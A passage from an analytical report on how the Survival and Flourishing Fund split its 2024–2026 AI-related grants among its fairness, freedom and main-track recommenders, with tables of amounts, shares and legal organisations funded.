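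The rules of the round may have contributed to the shift. Only one of the 21 recipients lacked a Speculation Grant, so the recommenders were now choosing almost entirely from applicants whom the Speculators had approved. The fund had also introduced matching pledges, which added to whatever an organisation raised from other donors, and the software gave a boost to applicants who accepted them. For example, $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000 was a pledge of 25 cents for every outside dollar, so GovAI had to raise almost $2.8 million elsewhere to claim the full pledge. A group with rich donors can accept such terms more easily than a university laboratory like Wang's, which had no matching pledge.

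The total is harder to explain because the published results fit two explanations. Tallinn may have reduced the weight he gave the Fairness recommenders, or the recommenders may have seen few applicants who needed more funding, so their curves fell to zero quickly.

The Freedom recommenders' $13.99 million included money for organizations concerned with extinction and security, so the total does not show that the fund had come to prefer freedom to fairness. Their biggest recommendation was $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned about human extinction. Its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were on the Main Track and presumably could not fund it themselves. The Freedom recommenders also directed $749,000 to a RAND Corporation centre on technology and security. Mowshowitz, a Freedom recommender in both years, wrote that he remained mainly focused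 on people helping to ensure that AI does not kill everyone.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that its totals by track were less meaningful than before because recommenders had so often crossed the boundaries between tracks. It therefore also published totals based on the values that applicants had flagged on their forms. Applicants who flagged only fairness received $3.6 million, those who flagged only freedom $1.11 million, and those who flagged both $10.71 million. The other $18.91 million went to applicants who flagged neither.

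The Fairness Track's recommenders directed only $1.8 million in total, so at least half of the $3.6 million must have come from outside the track. At least $2.17 million of the Freedom recommenders' money went to applicants who had not flagged freedom.

The share of the 2025 round that went to fairness thus depends heavily on the definition.

| What counts as fairness in 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
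| Money for a laboratory that mainly studies unfair automated decisions | $170,000 | 0.5% |
| Money that Fairness recommenders directed | $1.80 million | 5.2% |
| Money for applicants who flagged only fairness | $3.60 million | 10.5% |
| Money for applicants who flagged fairness, with or without freedom | $14.31 million | 41.7% |

The highest figure is the least informative, because applicants lost nothing by ticking both boxes and might gain the attention of six more recommenders. The lowest figure is a minimum, since it covers only Wang's laboratory, and larger organisations may have spent some of their general support on similar research. It is still the fairest figure to compare with the 2015 grants, because the 2015 count was also by subject. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts 86 percent of the money under AI and 7 percent under biosecurity, but these categories are too broad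 to help here, because AI includes both a laboratory that studies discrimination and an institute that studies superintelligence.

### Two sets of legal organisations

The fund also supported legal organisations, and in 2024 the Fairness recommenders chose entirely different ones from everybody else.

| Legal organisation, 2024 | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
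| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | $266,000 | $0 | $0 | $11,000 | $278,000 |
| JUSTICE | $0 | $0 | $258,000 | $0 | $258,000 |
| Center for Law and AI Risk | $62,000 | $52,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $134,000 |
| Legal Safety Lab | $29,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $29,000 |
| Foxglove | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

JUSTICE works on access to justice and human rights in Britain, and Foxglove brings cases against technology companies and governments over harm they are already causing. The three other groups focus mainly on the dangers of advanced AI and other powerful technologies. Cambridge researchers had argued that the present and future problems of AI should be considered together, and one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was a Main Track recommender in 2025. In 2024, however, the fund made separate legal grants for present and future problems, and a different set of recommenders supported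 each.

The five grants total $704,000, or 3.7 percent of the round. Law and accountability received 3.8 percent of the 2015 money, so by this measure law kept about the same share in a fund focused on existential risk. More than a third of the legal money came from the Fairness recommenders.

The Fairness Track funded no legal organisation in 2025. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology received $150,000 that year, a third of it as a matching pledge, and the Legal Safety Lab received $101,000, both entirely from the Main Track. Together these grants made up 0.7 percent of the round. Including the $251,000 for OAISIS, which helps people inside AI companies report their concerns, would raise the share to 1.5 percent. Both figures understate the share that went to legal work, because research institutes such as GovAI do some too. The legal organisations still receiving grants all worked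 mainly on advanced AI and its developers.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) kept the Fairness Track and again planned to give it three recommenders and $2 million to $4 million, the same amount as in 2025. The rest of the program grew. Fairness was about 20 percent of the total planned budget in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it was 14 percent of the budget for the three tracks and 10 percent of the full budget of $20 million to $40 million.

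The difference comes from a bigger Main Track and three new theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and technologies people could use to enhance their own bodies and minds. Each theme round had a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million and recommenders with expertise in its subject. The fund wanted these rounds to reach organisations it might not have supported before, and the climate and animal rounds were open to work unconnected with AI. Fairness became a smaller part of the fund's plans as its scope broadened.

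Competition for the recommenders' attention also increased. The head of the company that runs the S-Process, replying to *SFF is very suboptimal*, said there were about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. Recommenders had to skim all of them but form an opinion on only 50. The critic, who had expected to spend 30 hours and spent many more, read no application in full and reported that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Under this pressure, recommenders may well favour organisations they already know, and few people in AI safety know the academic laboratories that study discrimination. The fund was also testing limits on the share of its money that goes to "advocacy" projects, which could affect groups that bring lawsuits or campaign to change the law.

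The fund expected to announce results for all three tracks in September 2026 and for the theme rounds by the end of November. As of early December, neither set appears to be public.
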